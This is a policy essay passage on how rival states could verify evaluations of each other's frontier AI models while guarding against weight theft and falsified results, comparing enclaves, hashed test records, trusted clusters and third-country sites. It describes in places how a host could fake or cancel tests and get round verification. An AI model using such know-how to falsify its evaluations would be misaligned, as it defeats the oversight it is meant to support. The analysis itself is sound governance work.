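Records of the test create a similar problem, because more detailed records make the run easier to check but also make the weights easier to leak. The replies alone are too small to carry much of the model, but some checks also compare its internal values. Suppose the enclave released 8,000 of these values for each token in a test of ten million tokens, at two bytes each. The records would total 160 gigabytes, or 16 per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model, so a cap on output that allowed them would protect very little.

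Some of the most informative tests have the same drawback. Trask and colleagues note, for example, that evaluators need direct access to the weights to steer a model's internal activity.

Cankaya and colleagues reduce the conflict over records by leaving the records with the data centre's operator and sending only hashes to the checking side. Any records the checking side picks go to a separate facility. In the system overview, Cankaya says the checking side relies on such a facility for accuracy and the audited side relies on it for secrecy.

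This method works best when the operator owns the secrets in the records. If State B hosted State A's model, the operator shouldn't keep the records. The company shouldn't have them either, because they contain the evaluator's questions. The enclave would have to encrypt the records for the evaluator, and State B could still read them if it had broken the enclave. The method also assumes that somebody physically monitors both buildings, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues don't try to solve.

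Keeping the test questions secret prevents State B from training its model on them, but also from checking them. A model's owner might worry that the questions are unfair, or meant to draw out military secrets or the company's methods. According to Baker and colleagues, the owner can limit what the tests reveal and ensure that the tests can run the model but not read individual weights. The evaluator could also show the owner more of the tests, although this makes cheating easier. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices.

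The owner still would not know whether the questions are fair. The evaluator could commit to a pool of 10,000 questions, let the owner read 200 chosen at random, and then discard those 200, losing only 2 per cent of the pool. If 2 per cent of the questions were improper, the owner would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them.

The right to cancel a test also causes trouble. If State B hosts State A's model, the company will want to stop the test when a camera shows somebody opening the machine. But a company that can stop a test for security reasons can also stop one that is going badly, and it may be impossible to tell why it did so. The agreement could let the company cancel freely until it releases the key to the weights. After that, a cancelled run would have to count as unfinished and be repeated before the company could release the model.

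### Judging each host

These conflicts are easier to manage if the states first choose where to run the model, based on who could steal the weights there, and then decide what makes a result acceptable, based on how the host could falsify it. The four kinds of host show how far this rule works.

With current hardware, State A should not send its strongest unreleased model to State B's data centre. Checking the score would not make up for the loss of the weights, and the company can house the model itself. State A might reasonably send an older model, or one that will be published anyway, and then falsification matters more than theft.

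If State B houses its own model, theft of the weights by the host is no longer a problem. The design should then concentrate on falsification, since a signature from State B's machine isn't enough reason for State A to accept a score. Rivals should normally each house their own models.

Baker and colleagues describe a better option, called a trusted cluster. The checking state supplies, secures and operates the machines. The model's owner controls the surroundings by supervising the operators, searching them for storage devices as they leave, blocking radio signals and limiting what the cluster sends out. If State A ran such a cluster in State B, it might be able to read State B's weights, but it would have to get them past State B's guards. An operator could perhaps smuggle out a decryption key, but the key would be useless without the encrypted weights, which State B could keep in the building.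 Baker and colleagues acknowledge that guards might take bribes, but owners already accept that risk in their own data centres.

Even with a trusted cluster, State A would have to confirm that State B had supplied the right model. Until then, it should treat a passing result as weak evidence and keep preparing for a dangerous model.

Evaluation hardware in a third country would have to be protected against both threats, since the host may want a copy of either side's model and might sell a false result. Such a site would be more useful for settling disputes than for routine tests. If only one evaluation in 20 led to a dispute, the expected loss from theft there would fall from 5 units per evaluation to 0.25. The agreement would have to limit how often each side could demand a re-run, because a state that had bribed the third country's technicians could start disputes just to bring its rival's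 weights there.

If a model's weights are public, the evaluator should run the test in its own country. If the company only plans to publish them, the states should treat the model as closed until its release. A thief who stole the weights before then would get them only a few weeks early if the model passed the test, but if it failed, the company might never publish it.

The rule fails if the only safe place for the weights is one whose results the other side can't trust. For the largest models, this is nearly the case today. State B's weights are safest in its own data centre, but State A can't rely on the enclave there, zero-knowledge proofs aren't yet feasible for models that large, and the two states have yet to build a trusted cluster. State A would want State B to move the model to a machine that State A trusts, and State B would refuse. The risk of falsification would then limit where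 the model could run, and the two states might find no acceptable site. They could still practise on smaller models, for which proofs are feasible.

The rule also covers only the theft of weights, not of test questions, which the evaluator has to guard wherever the test takes place.

### What existing proposals support

None of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements is organised around this rule. Baker and colleagues treat theft and falsification as problems for enclaves to solve together. They don't expect enclaves in current and upcoming AI chips to be robust, so they put much of their effort into devices outside the chips. In their basic case, a state runs its own models on its own chips, so they mostly guard against theft by the checking side. This focus suits the case where State B hosts its own model better than the case where it hosts a rival's.

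Scher and Thiergart name three main difficulties in testing another country's models: testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the tests effective. Security for both parties includes preventing theft, and testing the correct model affects whether the result is true. They say physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often replace technology that isn't ready. They want work to start early on securing weights against theft and on data centres that both sides trust, but call the trusted computing needed for re-runs "a tall order".

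Harack and colleagues combine verification hardware inside each state's data centres with a mutually verified data centre for private computations. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Their emphasis on the trade-off between openness and security most strongly supports the claim that fear of exposure limits participation, but that trade-off concerns a state's secrets in general, not just model weights.

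In the abstract of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a team from China and the West, describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They don't say which threat should come first. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with governments and companies. If the approaches do complement each other, states could use proofs for models small enough to allow them, and rely on inspectors and trusted machines for the rest.

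Baker et al. and Harack et al. support the participation argument. Baker et al. also support the doubts about enclaves, as do Scher and Thiergart. The comparison of what State A can undo, the fictional losses and the rule for choosing a site before judging a result are inferences from the published attacks and checks. They would need revising if, for example, someone built an enclave that could withstand a state with physical access to it.
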